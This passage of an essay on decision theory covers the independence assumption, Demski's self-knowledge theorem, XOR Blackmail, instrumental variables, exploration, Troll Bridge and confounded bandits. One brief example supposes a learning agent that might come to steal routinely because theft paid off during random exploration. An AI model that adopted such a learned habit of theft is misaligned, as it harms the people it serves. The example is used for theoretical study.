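This makes sense only if deciding on an act and performing it are different events. For example, the agent might decide to smoke and then find that the shop is closed. In the lesion case, suppose the lesion affects what people decide but is unrelated to whether something interrupts them afterwards.

| | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
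|---|---|---|
| Agent has decided to smoke | −70 | −80 |
| Agent has decided to abstain | −10 | −20 |

Only the decision to smoke is ratifiable. An agent that has decided to abstain has good evidence that it is healthy, and would then do better to smoke. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that has decided to take one box is 99% sure that the box is full, and would gain $1,000 by taking both. So only the decision to take both boxes is ratifiable.

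In matching pennies against a good predictor, neither heads nor tails is ratifiable, because deciding on either is a reason to play the other. James Joyce argues that the agent should reach a state of belief in which the two are equally probable, which makes them equally good. He distinguishes what CDT requires the agent to believe from what it requires the agent to do. On this view, the decision is the state of belief, and either act is consistent with it.

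Ratifiability doesn't always favor CDT's answer. Suppose the agent's hand slips 1% of the time, so that it takes the option it decided against, and a perfect predictor foresees the slips too. Whichever option the agent decides on, it still expects $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both, so only taking one box is ratifiable. The decision doesn't remove the correlation because the prediction depends on the act itself.

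### A theorem about knowing your own strategy

Abram Demski turned these ideas into a theorem about agents that choose mixed strategies. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each available act, and the agent picks an act at random according to those probabilities. Demski represents the problem as a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The variable D is the strategy the agent selects, and A is the act it then performs.

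The theorem has four assumptions:

- An EDT agent gives more than some tiny minimum probability only to acts with the highest conditional value, and a CDT agent does the same with causal value.
- Every act keeps at least that minimum probability, so the agent can condition on it. This is a form of exploration.
- The agent knows which strategy it is selecting. Demski calls this mixed-strategy ratifiability.
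- Nothing except D directly influences A. Demski calls this mixed-strategy implementability.

Given these assumptions, the strategies that an agent can consistently select are the same under CDT and EDT.

The proof takes only a few steps. In a causal diagram, CDT evaluates an act by cutting the arrows that lead into A and then setting A to the act. EDT sets A to the act without cutting anything, so it also changes its beliefs about the causes of A. The only arrow into A comes from D, and any more distant cause, such as a lesion or a personality that the predictor has studied, can reach A only through D. Once the agent knows D, learning A tells it nothing about those causes. Statisticians say that D screens A off from them. In the notation used earlier,

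E[U(a) | A = a, D = d] = E[U(a) | D = d],

which is the independence assumption for an agent that already knows its strategy.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor can read the agent's strategy with 99% accuracy but can't foresee the random number the agent uses to carry it out. An agent that knows it will almost certainly take both boxes thinks the opaque box is 1% likely to be full, whichever act the random number picks. It therefore values taking one box at $10,000 and taking both at $11,000. An agent that knows it will almost certainly take one box values these options at $990,000 and $991,000, so it also prefers both boxes, which is inconsistent with its strategy. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) therefore takes both boxes, as one that follows causal decision theory does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse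 if both betray than if neither does. An EDT agent betrays its own copy in this game for the same reason, provided that the two use separate random numbers.

So the agent can assume independence, but it loses about $980,000. Self-knowledge makes EDT agree with CDT, even in cases where EDT agents were getting richer. Demski accepts this and concludes that we should seek the better outcomes through other means, such as updateless reasoning or bargaining, rather than through a better theory of what would happen if the agent acted differently.

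A reader might object that the agent should choose between strategies, not acts. Its expected utility would then depend on its choice of strategy, since it expects about $980,000 more if it conditions on selecting "almost always take one box" than if it conditions on selecting the opposite. Demski acknowledges that the theorem would fail for an agent that compared strategies this way, but points out that an agent can't both know its strategy and condition on having a different one, because the different one would have zero probability. This is a fair defense of the theorem, but it is less reassuring for an agent deciding whether to change its design. The value of a single act under its present strategy, like the poker player's $55 for one more bluff, doesn't measure the value of changing the strategy.

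### Nearly knowing your own strategy

No realistic agent knows its strategy exactly, so Demski also gives an approximate version. The agent may be unsure which strategy it will select, but it rules out any strategy in which some act's log probability differs from its true value by more than ε. For small ε, this means it knows each probability to within a fraction ε of its true value. This version also requires the agent's choice to respond continuously to its beliefs, but it drops the requirement that each act have a minimum probability.

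An act is then only weak evidence about D. The probabilities that any two remaining strategies give the act differ by at most a factor of e^(2ε), so learning the act changes the odds of any hidden cause by at most that factor. As ε shrinks, the values that CDT and EDT give to each act converge. Demski uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that each theory has a stable choice. The two choices need not be close, but we can design versions of both theories that come as close as we like to any solution of the exact theorem.

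How accurate the self-knowledge has to be depends on the stakes. In the lesion case, take an agent that knows its own probabilities to within one part in twenty (ε = 0.05) and thinks it has the lesion with probability 0.5. The odds can change by a factor of at most 1.105, so smoking raises the probability of the lesion to at most 0.525 and abstaining lowers it to at least 0.475. This difference lowers the expected utility of smoking by at most 5, while smoking itself adds 10, so EDT still recommends smoking and the agent can rely on the independence assumption. In Newcomb's problem, the same difference of 0.05 would be worth $50,000, compared with a gain of $1,000 from taking the second box, so the agent could not rely on the assumption. To be sure of agreeing with CDT when it starts at even odds, it would need an ε of about 0.001.

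### Can anything else influence the act?

The theorem's weakest assumption is that nothing except the strategy influences the act, which the lesion could violate. Suppose the lesion causes an urge to smoke and also weakens the hand control of people with the urge, so that 90% of people with the urge and the lesion smoke, compared with 60% of people with the urge but no lesion. An agent with the urge is 90% likely to have the lesion. This rises to 93% if it smokes and falls to 69% if it abstains. Smoking is then worth about −83 and abstaining about −69, so EDT again recommends abstaining, even though the agent knows about its urge. EDT agrees with CDT only if the probability of having the lesion given smoking exceeds the probability given abstaining by less than 0.1.

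Participants in the forum discussion *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* disagree about which version of the story is standard. One of them argues that if the lesion affects the ability to reason, the agent may be unable to carry out some strategies, or may succeed only some of the time, so what it should do becomes ill defined. Calling it ill defined seems too strong to me as a general rule, since advice can still be useful to someone who follows it 90% of the time, but the theorem no longer covers such an agent.

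The assumption also fails if the predictor can foresee the random number the agent uses to choose. In matching pennies, an agent that knows it is playing 50–50 wins half the time against an opponent who knows only its strategy, and CDT and EDT both value each side at 1/2. If the opponent also foresees the random number, the two theories disagree just as they did against the perfect predictor.

Demski proposed handling such cases with a rule called the law of logical causality. If learning of an event would change the probability an agent gives to its own act, the agent must treat the event as an effect of the act. The agent then treats a perfect prediction as an effect of its choice, so CDT takes one box and agrees with EDT again. Huw Price defended a related view in 1992. According to the blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, he claimed that anyone who believes the contents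 of the opaque box depend evidentially on their choice must also believe the dependence is causal, whatever the story stipulates.

### XOR Blackmail

Demski lost confidence in this approach because of a problem called XOR Blackmail. An agent's house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. A perfect and honest predictor knows whether the house has termites and what the agent would do if it received a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house has termites or the agent will pay, but not both.

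Once the letter has arrived, if the agent pays, the house has no termites and the agent loses $1,000. If the agent refuses, the house has termites and the agent loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, even though paying doesn't get rid of termites. On average, an agent that always pays loses $10,990, because it receives the letter whenever its house has no termites, while an agent that always refuses loses $10,000. UDT compares these two policies before any letter arrives, so it recommends refusing.

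Knowing its own strategy doesn't help the EDT agent. Suppose it knows that it refuses with probability 0.99 and pays with probability 0.01, using a random number that the predictor can foresee. Before the letter arrives, the random number is independent of whether the house has termites. The letter arrives if the house has termites and the agent will refuse, or if the house is sound and the agent will pay. Each case has a probability of 0.0099. After reading the letter, the agent is 50% likely to pay, although its strategy gives paying a probability of 1%, and its act is now a perfect sign of whether the house has termites.

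Termites and the agent's response both help determine whether the letter arrives, so learning that it has arrived makes the two correlated. Statisticians call a common effect like this a collider and warn against controlling for it. Conditioning on everything the agent knows is therefore riskier than the smoking example suggests, because in that example the agent conditions on a common cause, which removes a correlation. But the agent can't ignore the letter, because it has to decide how to respond to it.

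In *XOR Blackmail & Causality* (2017), Demski could not find a causal diagram that represented the problem faithfully. The law of logical causality would require the agent to treat the termites as an effect of refusing to pay. Demski had been willing to accept odd results where an EDT agent could never learn the causal facts by experimenting, because nobody could say where those supposed facts came from. But it seems clear that the letter does not influence the termites, and this is hard to dismiss as wishful thinking. A note added to the theorem therefore describes Demski as "much less optimistic" about its general lesson, though the proof is still valid for problems that meet its assumptions.

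### Agents with imperfect self-knowledge

David Lewis made a more general objection to the tickle defense in 1981. He argued that even if a perfectly rational agent knows its own beliefs and desires, a decision theory should also advise agents that don't. If a person who is bad at introspection faces the smoking lesion problem, EDT will tell them to abstain from smoking. *Decision Theory without Luminosity* (2023) starts from the similar observation that we sometimes misidentify our own probabilities, utilities and available acts.

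Demski doubts that advanced artificial agents would face any fundamental barrier to introspection, and cites formal results, including logical induction, that allow a system to hold accurate beliefs about itself. These results answer the objection for some idealized agents. But a logical inductor's beliefs about itself become accurate only in the limit, and the calculations above show that a small error can matter when a lot of money depends on a prediction.

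Computer programs also have a difficulty that Eells didn't consider. If a predictor runs a copy of the agent, the common cause of the choice and the prediction is the result of the computation they both run. An agent that knows its initial beliefs and desires still doesn't know that result until it finishes deliberating. By then it knows what it will do, so there is no variation left for comparing acts. A mixed strategy restores the variation only if the copy uses different random numbers.

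Easwaran, Levinstein and Shear (2026), in *Tickles, iteration, and habits*, compare EDT and CDT with functional decision theory, which takes one box in some versions of Newcomb's problem and both in others. They note that concrete instances of the problem have messy features that complicate the analysis. Repetition is one such feature. If an agent faces the same predictor every day and the predictor learns from the agent's record, today's choice helps to cause tomorrow's prediction, so even a CDT agent has a reason to take one box. The agent can also learn about its own habits from that record, so today's choice gives it less new evidence about today's box. For example, an agent that has taken one box on each of the last thousand days already expects the box to be full.

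Vassend's objection to EDT applies even when there is no confounder, so controlling for confounders doesn't answer it. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of recovering if left alone and a 30% chance if treated, and is equally likely to choose either. Intuitively, doing nothing has no influence on recovery and treatment makes it less likely, so doing nothing is better. Vassend argues that EDT can't represent this reasoning. In EDT, an act is irrelevant to recovery if the probability of recovery given the act equals the overall probability of recovery. The overall probability is an average over the acts, here 45%, so doing nothing appears to raise the chance of recovery by 15 points. An act that leaves the probability at the average can never be the single best one.

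The figures in this example are invented, but they show that the objection does not challenge the independence assumption. The chance of recovery is 60% without treatment and 30% with it, whether or not the patient learns that they will refuse treatment. CDT and EDT both recommend doing nothing. Vassend objects that EDT misses the reason for this recommendation, and the article explicitly presents its main point as one about inferences, not verdicts. The objection is relevant here because it shows that two theories can assign the same values without giving the same account of what causes what.

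### Should an agent have probabilities for its own acts?

All these repairs assume that an agent can assign probabilities to its acts while choosing between them. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny this, and they have arguments besides the betting argument discussed earlier. Spohn thinks such probabilities are useless in making a choice, since a decision theory should rank options by their worth and not by how likely the agent is to take them. Levi argues that an agent who is certain of choosing rationally, and sees that an option is inferior, would have to give that option a probability of zero. It would then no longer be an option, and the agent would have nothing left to choose between.

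If an agent can't assign probabilities to its own acts, it can't state the independence assumption from its own standpoint, because the covariance between U(a) and the claim that A = a requires a probability for that claim. Treating conditional probabilities as basic gives a value only to the left-hand side of the equation between averages. The agent can then be 99% sure of a full box given that it takes one box, without having any probability for taking one box. But the right-hand side depends on the unconditional probability of a full box, which is somewhere between 1% and 99%, depending on how likely the agent is to take one box, so it has no definite value without a probability for the act.

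The same arithmetic gives an objection to Spohn and Levi, who hold that a deliberating agent should not assign probabilities to its own choices. Suppose an agent thinks the opaque box is 50% likely to be full, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes. These opinions imply that the agent is 50% likely to take one box. Spohn and Levi would therefore have to forbid the agent from having an opinion about the contents of a box, even though those contents were settled yesterday.

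Joyce replies to Levi that beliefs about one's own decisions are unusual because they are self-fulfilling. When deciding to do something makes an agent confident that it will, the agent tends to do it, so the belief is part of how the decision produces the act. Wlodek Rabinowicz found that neither the betting argument nor the argument from uselessness rules out self-prediction. Alan Hájek goes further in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), arguing that an agent can rationally assign probabilities to its own acts. Matching pennies is a good reply to the charge of uselessness, because a CDT agent that thinks it will probably play heads has a reason to play tails. Fusco's defense of CDT also depends on the agent's probabilities for its acts changing as it deliberates.

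Levi's point about certainty is harder to dismiss, but it applies only at the end of deliberation. An agent that has finished evaluating its options and is sure it will take the best one gives the others zero probability, and can no longer condition on them. Before then, the agent doesn't know which option will turn out best, and it can be uncertain about its act for the same reason it can be uncertain about the billionth digit of pi.

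Liu and Price's digital assistant offers a middle position that suits the agents in tiling proofs. Spohn and Levi could say that the logical inductor, which produces the probabilities, is predicting the agent, while the component that chooses is deliberating. The independence assumption would then be a condition on the inductor's probabilities. Appel's proof requires only this, since it uses those probabilities to compare the maximizer with its rivals.

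## Using random exploration as an instrument

An agent that can't find out what determines its choices can explore, which means acting at random with a small probability ε, and learn from those random actions. The draft lottery provided similar randomness in Angrist's study of Vietnam veterans, where some of the men served because of the lottery, whatever they expected to gain by serving. Economists call a source of variation like the lottery an instrument, and they have argued for decades about when an instrument works and what it measures.

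### The flu letters

In *Instrumental Variables*, Imbens (2014) explains the method with a flu vaccine experiment by McDonald, Hiu and Tierney. The researchers couldn't decide who got vaccinated, so they sent randomly chosen physicians a letter encouraging them to vaccinate their patients.

| | No letter | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,389 | 1,472 |
| Vaccinated | 18.9% | 30.8% |
| In hospital for flu-related reasons | 9.3% | 7.8% |

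A direct comparison suggests that the vaccine was useless, since 8.5% of vaccinated patients and 8.5% of unvaccinated ones went to hospital. But the patients who got vaccinated may have been at higher risk to begin with. The letters went out at random, so apart from luck, any difference between the two columns is an effect of the letters. They raised vaccination by 11.8 percentage points and lowered hospital visits by about 1.5 points. If the letters affected hospital visits only by getting people vaccinated, the extra 11.8% of patients who got the vaccine must account for the whole reduction. Dividing one difference by the other gives the Wald ratio:

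(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0]) = −0.0148 / 0.1184 ≈ −0.125

Here Z is 1 if the physician got a letter, X is 1 if the patient got the vaccine, and Y is 1 if the patient went to hospital. For the patients whose vaccination depended on the letter, the vaccine lowered the chance of a hospital visit by an estimated 12.5 percentage points. The standard error is 9 percentage points, so the data are consistent with no effect.

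The conditions behind this calculation come from Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1996), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*:

- **Independence.** The letters are unrelated to how healthy the patients would be with or without the vaccine, and to how they would respond to a letter.
- **Exclusion.** The letters affect hospital visits only through vaccination.
- **Relevance.** The letters change how many people get vaccinated.
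- **Monotonicity.** No patient gets vaccinated without a letter but refuses with one.

Monotonicity is the least obvious of these. It leaves three kinds of patient: always-takers, who get the vaccine either way (about 19%), never-takers, who refuse it either way (69%), and compliers, who get it only if there is a letter (12%). The Wald ratio is then the average effect on compliers, which economists call the local average treatment effect. Without monotonicity, the ratio can have the wrong sign. Suppose a letter persuades 20% of patients and puts off another 10%, and the vaccine lowers the risk by 5 points for the first group and 15 points for the second. The letters would then raise vaccination by 10 points and hospital visits by half a point. The ratio would be a 5-point increase in risk, although the vaccine helps everyone in both groups. Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Identification and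 Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, prove that an otherwise valid instrument doesn't identify any meaningful average effect without a condition like this one.

Sending the letters at random guarantees independence but, as Imbens and Wooldridge (2007) point out, not exclusion. A physician who gets a reminder about the flu season might also tell patients to wash their hands. If that advice lowered hospital visits by one percentage point among all patients, it would account for 8.4 of the 12.5 points, because the Wald ratio divides everything by 0.118. The counts give some reason to worry about this, since they imply that compliers went to hospital 12.0% of the time without the vaccine and −0.5% of the time with it, which is impossible. This could be chance, but Imbens also warns that the data may not fit the exclusion condition.

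### An agent that obeys a coin

The trading agent discussed earlier can't tell when its price feed is stale. Trading is worth 7 on an average day, but the trades the agent chooses to make earn only about 0.8 each, because stale prices look like bargains. Suppose the agent flips a coin every morning. With probability ε = 0.1 it uses the coin to decide whether to trade, and otherwise it follows its own judgment.

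| | Coin says trade | Coin says stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which the agent trades | 33.4% | 23.4% |
| Average profit per day | 0.88 | 0.18 |

The Wald ratio is 0.70 / 0.10 = 7. By using the coin, the agent gets the correct value of E[U(trade)] even though it never learns which days were stale. This makes exploration an attractive repair for the independence assumption because, unlike the repair by self-knowledge, it doesn't require the agent to understand its own motives.

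We can translate the four conditions for such an agent as follows.

| Condition | What it requires of exploration |
|---|---|
| Independence | The random number is unrelated to U(a) and to what the agent would otherwise have done |
| Exclusion | Action a pays the same whether the agent explored or decided on it |
| Relevance | The agent explores often enough to learn something |
| Monotonicity | The agent never does the opposite of what the coin says because the coin says it |

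Monotonicity holds if the coin flip overrides the agent's judgment. It could fail only if the coin flip were advice that the agent sometimes took as a reason to do the opposite.

The agent also has two advantages over the flu researchers. It knows which days are its compliers, because they are the days on which it obeyed the coin, whereas the researchers can't be sure that any particular patient is one. And since chance alone decides when the agent obeys, those days are a fair sample of all its days, while patients who change their minds because of a letter may be quite unusual.

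### When exploring changes the payoff

Imbens calls exclusion the most critical condition and typically the most controversial. Economists have often used the weather as an instrument because nobody can choose it. At the Fulton fish market in New York, storms at sea make fish scarce. On stormy days, the log price is 0.34 higher and the log quantity sold is 0.36 lower, so a 1% rise in price reduces the amount people buy by roughly 1.1%. This estimate is good only if storms don't also change how much fish people want.

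Economists studying civil conflict used rainfall as an instrument for income. In 2015, Heather Sarsons found that rainfall predicts conflict about as well in places where dams protect incomes from the rain as in places without dams, which suggests that rain also affects conflict in some other way. Jonathan Mellon has since listed 194 variables that earlier studies had linked to the weather, any of which could be a second route from the weather to the outcome.

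The weather has these other effects by accident, but something in an agent's environment might respond to exploration on purpose. *Troll Bridge*, by Abram Demski, describes a decision problem of the same name by Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Staying gives a utility of 0 and crossing safely gives +10, but a troll will destroy the bridge, giving −10, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". Demski gives several versions, which differ in what counts as a dumb reason. The original is purely logical and involves no exploration. The most relevant version here is for reinforcement learners that do no logical reasoning, and in it the troll destroys the bridge whenever the learner crosses because it is exploring.

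Suppose the learner's initial estimate of the value of crossing is a little below 0. It then crosses only when it explores, the bridge blows up every time, and the estimate falls to −10, although a deliberate crossing would have yielded +10. More exploration won't correct this, and neither will keeping separate records for exploratory and deliberate crossings, because the learner never crosses deliberately. If its initial estimate is high enough, it crosses deliberately from the beginning and gets +10 nearly every time.

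Demski sees nothing wrong with the learner's reaction, since crossing goes badly every time it tries. A later post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, grants that a troll can fool such learners by punishing exploration but says this misses the point of the problem. Even if it misses the point that interests Demski, the case is a clear failure of exclusion, because the learner's data are accurate about crossing at random but wrong by 20 about crossing on purpose.

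Demski's own interest is in agents that reason logically. For an exploring agent of this kind, the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses because it is exploring, or if Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, which the agent uses in its proofs) is inconsistent. The agent can reason like this:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing yields −10. There is also a proof that staying yields 0.
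2. The agent would then cross only if it were exploring or if its logic were inconsistent.
3. The troll destroys the bridge in both cases, so crossing really would yield −10.

The agent has now proved that if "crossing yields −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. So the agent proves that crossing yields −10 and never crosses deliberately. Demski reports that the same thing happens to an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor, but leaves the proof out of the post. Such an agent might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then stop when it finds the argument.

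A commenter thought this reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have convinced itself of something it had no good reason to believe. Demski replies with an analogy to chess, where you have to work out what a move leads to before you can call it insane. Otherwise you might be reasoning in a circle, rejecting the move because only a mad player would make it, when your one sign that such a player must be mad is that you reject the move yourself. This seems right to me, and it also describes well how the independence assumption fails in the agent's own beliefs. The agent treats "I cross" as evidence about why it is crossing, and the bridge comes down because of that reason rather than the crossing itself.

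An environment can also make exploration look better than deliberate action. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard in a world where everyone explores. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code. Stealing might bring a high reward as a rare random action, because the interviewer may be unable to foresee it or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. But an agent that learned from this to steal routinely would look untrustworthy and wouldn't get the job.

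Ordinary accidents are even worse instruments than deliberate exploration. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent that always takes the left path expects to go right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, in which case it would be insane and a lot of other things would go wrong. Because the cosmic ray damages the agent as well as changing its path, the agent would learn very little about the right path from the accident.

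### When something foresees the random numbers

Computers usually produce "random" numbers by running a fixed calculation on a starting value called a seed. Anyone who has the seed and the program can work out all the numbers in advance. If a predictor does this, the seed influences both the agent's exploratory actions and what the predictor does about them, so the two are not independent.

In a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent usually takes both boxes but occasionally flips a coin to decide, and the predictor is right 99% of the time about whatever it can foresee.

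| | Average after a random "one box" | Average after a random "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor foresees only the agent's usual choice | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Predictor also foresees the coin | $990,000 | $11,000 |

In the top row, the coin is a valid instrument. The agent can use it to find that taking the second box adds $1,000, the same difference that CDT calculates. In the bottom row, the contents of the opaque box depend on the coin, so the agent's records match EDT's values instead.

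By an economist's standards, the coin in the bottom row is not a valid instrument for measuring what the second box adds. But it gives the better forecast of how much the agent would earn by deliberately taking one box from now on. The predictor foresees deliberate choices too, so an agent that settles on one box will find about $990,000 on average. The valid instrument meets every condition on the list, but it measures only what the second box adds, so an agent that relied on it would keep taking both boxes and earn $11,000.

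The random numbers must also be unpredictable to the agent itself. Demski and Garrabrant explain that if the agent could tell when it wasn't about to explore, it might treat those occasions as a separate case and refuse to apply what it had learned by exploring. To avoid this, they suggest a rule that uses the agent's confidence instead of random numbers: if the agent becomes too sure which action it will take, it takes a different one. Demski treats this rule and ordinary exploration as closely related, which is also why the troll can count either one as a dumb reason for crossing.

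### When exploration is too rare

Economists call an instrument weak if it has little effect on the treatment. The Wald ratio then divides by a number close to zero, so noise in the numerator makes the estimate vary widely. The trading agent has an incentive to explore rarely, because random trades lose money or miss opportunities, but exploring rarely makes the instrument weak.

Suppose the agent wants to estimate the value of a trade with a standard error of 1. The profit from a random trade has a standard deviation of 9, so the agent needs 81 random trades. With ε = 0.1, it makes one random trade every 20 days on average and needs about 1,600 days. With ε = 0.01, it needs about 16,000 days.

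An outsider who could see the coin and the trades, but not which days the agent obeyed the coin, would need many more days of data than the agent, because they would have to use the Wald ratio on all the days together. They would need around 22,000 days with ε = 0.1 and more than two million with ε = 0.01. Cutting the exploration rate by a factor of ten makes the agent wait ten times as long and the outsider about a hundred times as long. So the agent has a milder version of the economist's problem, as long as it remembers when it explored.

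Rare exploration also makes the Wald ratio more sensitive to small violations of exclusion. If the coin landing on "trade" had a side effect worth 0.1 a day, the estimate would be off by 1 with ε = 0.1 and by 10 with ε = 0.01, which is more than a trade is worth.

A natural compromise is to explore often at first and then less and less. Appel notes that the helpful guarantees for logical inductors apply only if the probability of an action falls slowly enough that its sum over all turns is infinite. An agent that explores with probability 1/n on turn n barely meets this condition, and can expect to explore only about 14 times in its first million turns. With a probability of 1/n², the sum is about 1.6, so the agent can expect to explore fewer than two times ever.

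Exploration is hopeless for learning about long sequences of unusual actions. If an agent takes each unusual action only through exploration, with probability 0.05, a particular run of ten has a probability of about one in ten trillion. Appel makes this criticism of conditioning on whole sequences in the write-up of Eisenstat's theorem. A rival in charge for ten turns might choose such a run, and the estimates would then depend on "a run of extraordinary luck" with exploration.

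### The dispute over what a valid instrument measures

Even if all four conditions hold, economists disagree about whether the estimate is useful when people know something about their own gains. Heckman (1997), in *Instrumental Variables*, argues that when people respond differently to a program, the usual argument for instruments fails unless those differences don't affect who joins. He concludes that in the likely case where people act on private information about their gains, the method doesn't estimate anything economically interesting.

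An invented training program shows the problem. A randomly assigned subsidy persuades some people to enroll.

| Share of people | Gain from training | When they enroll |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | Always |
| 30% | 10 | Only with the subsidy |
| 50% | −5 | Never |

The subsidy raises enrollment by 30 percentage points and average earnings by 3, so the Wald ratio is 10. But the average gain from training is 6.5 across everyone and 30 among people who enroll without a subsidy. A government deciding whether to make the program compulsory needs the 6.5, and one deciding whether to abolish it needs the 30. The 10 is useful mainly to someone considering this particular subsidy. A larger subsidy, also assigned at random, might attract some of the people who would lose from training and give a different ratio.

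Deaton (2010), in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, calls a variable external if nothing in the model determines it, and exogenous if it is uncorrelated with the error term. The subsidy is external because a lottery assigned it. But if a researcher uses the average gain, 6.5, for everyone, the error term includes the amount by which each participant's gain differs from 6.5. That part of the error averages 4.7 across the population without the subsidy and 5.75 with it, so the subsidy is correlated with the error and isn't exogenous for the average gain. Deaton found the local average treatment effect hard to "make any sense of". Pearl asked whether researchers who report it are interested in compliers, or have chosen them because the mathematics happens to work.

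Imbens, who had already replied to Deaton in 2010, admits that compliers are an odd group to care about and that nobody tried to argue otherwise in the flu study. He defends estimating the effect for them because researchers use instruments when they can't run the experiment they wanted. If a medical trial had enrolled only men, he thinks researchers interested in everyone should still report the result for men and say what is missing. Without further assumptions, the data can show very little about the whole population. In the flu study, they show only that vaccinating everyone would change hospital visits by between −24 and +64 percentage points. In his Nobel lecture, *Causality in Econometrics* (2021), Imbens also credits this approach with bringing statisticians and economists closer together, because it states its assumptions in a form that people in many fields can understand.

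I think Imbens is right that a limited answer is better than none, and Heckman and Deaton are right that it often answers a different question from the one asked. Part of this dispute disappears for an exploring agent, because the days on which it follows the coin are a random sample of all days. The effect on compliers is therefore also the average effect over all days, so the trading agent does learn the 7 it wanted.

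The part of Heckman's argument that still holds is that choices carry information about gains. The agent that looked up two wages before choosing a job earned 7.5 on average at the first job when it chose to go there. If it sent itself there at random, it would learn only that the job pays 5 on average. An agent that used its exploration data to estimate the value of its own judgment would underestimate that value, because random exploration doesn't use that judgment.

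### The casino that reads its customers

The job example is harmless because the agent knows the wages when it chooses. If an agent's inclinations contain information that it doesn't know it has, ignoring them can be expensive. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, study this with an invented casino. (A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is one where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs.)

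The casino has two slot machines and has found that customers' choices depend on whether they are drunk and whether the machines are blinking. Sober customers go to machine 1 if the machines aren't blinking and machine 2 if they are, and drunk customers do the reverse. All four combinations are equally likely. The customers don't know any of this, but the machines can detect who is drunk and set the chance of winning accordingly.

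| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | **10%** | 50% | 40% | **20%** |
| Machine 2 | 50% | **10%** | **20%** | 40% |

The bold figures are for the machine the customer naturally chooses. Customers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a winning rate of at least 30%, so inspectors pay random customers to play on random machines. They find a winning rate of exactly 30% on both, and the casino passes.

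A standard learning algorithm does no better than the inspectors. Bareinboim and colleagues tried several, including one that explores with probability ε, and all ended up choosing about as well as a coin toss. The algorithms' estimates were correct, but each machine pays 30% on average when chance picks it, so there was no difference between the machines to find.

But the machines' payouts differ greatly once you take the player's inclination into account. Among players who are about to choose machine 1, half are sober with no blinking and half are drunk with blinking. Machine 1 pays them 15% on average and machine 2 pays them 45%. For players who are about to choose machine 2, these figures are reversed. So everyone should notice which machine they want to play and then play the other one. This triples their winnings, and a player who knew everything about the machines couldn't do better.

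The general rule is to choose the action a that maximizes

E[U(a) | the agent was about to do x].

To learn these values, the agent stops just before acting, records what it was about to do, and only then randomizes. Ordinary exploration loses this information because it doesn't record the inclination. In simulations of 1,000 plays, the researchers measured regret, the total shortfall from the best possible play. Regret was about 150 for an ordinary learner (a version of Thompson sampling, which picks options in proportion to how likely they are to be best). It was 11 for a learner that took the inclination into account, and about 1 for one that also started with the records of how customers did when they followed their inclinations.

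In a second casino, machine 1 pays out 40% of the time for people who choose it and machine 2 pays out 15%, but under random assignment they pay out 35% and 37.5% of the time. An agent would therefore always play machine 1 if it relied on its records and machine 2 if it relied on its experiments. The best policy is again for the agent to play the machine it doesn't feel like playing, which wins 45% of the time.

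In the first casino, E[U(machine 1)] is 0.30 but E[U(machine 1) | A = machine 1] is 0.15, so the independence assumption fails for an agent that follows its inclinations. The assumption holds again once the agent knows its inclination and chooses by flipping a coin. The inclination plays the same role as the urge to smoke in the tickle defense. The casino example also shows that the agent doesn't need to know what its inclination is evidence of, in this case the drink and the blinking lights.

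The method relies on the agent's inclination staying the same after the agent starts using the method. A gambler who has learned always to switch machines may begin to feel inclined toward the machine he would previously have switched to. If he then reverses that inclination too, he will again lose 85% of the time. The casino might also change the payouts if it notices that customers have begun to switch. Bareinboim and colleagues avoid both problems by using a fixed equation to produce the inclination and keeping the payout table fixed. A fixed equation is reasonable for a gambler's impulses, but a reasoning agent will usually take its own rule into account when it forms an intention.

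### Exploration and the tiling proof

Exploration both helps and hinders Appel's proof that a maximizer keeps its own design. The proof relies on conditional values. These are undefined for actions the maximizer never takes, and may be absurd for actions it takes only when something has gone wrong, as in the cosmic ray example. Exploration gives every action a positive probability and provides some data on it.

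But the proof also requires the maximizer to take the action with the highest conditional value, and an exploring agent sometimes doesn't. Suppose one action is worth 10 and the other is worth 4, and the agent flips a coin between them on 10% of turns and otherwise takes the better one. It takes the worse action 5% of the time, so it can expect 9.7 if it keeps control. A version of itself that doesn't explore can expect 10. The agent therefore has a reason to hand over control to that version, and the tiling argument fails even in a fair environment. Appel calls this a "weird tension" in the proof, because one step requires exploration while another requires the agent to always take the best action.

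The troll example makes the conflict sharper. An agent that crosses only when exploring estimates its utility conditional on crossing as −10. If it understood the troll's rule, it would see that another agent that crosses on purpose gets +10. Exploration has then made the agent's own choice to cross bad news, of the kind that Appel's fairness condition rules out.

An agent could justify exploring by the value of what it learns. In the example with 10 and 4, exploring loses an average of 0.3 utility per turn, which might be worthwhile while the agent is still unsure which action is better. As the agent learns, this loss stays the same but new information becomes less valuable. A maximizer that explores at a fixed rate will therefore eventually prefer a successor that doesn't explore. If the environment later changes, that successor will have no recent data about the actions it stopped taking.

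## Testing the assumption, and acting when it fails

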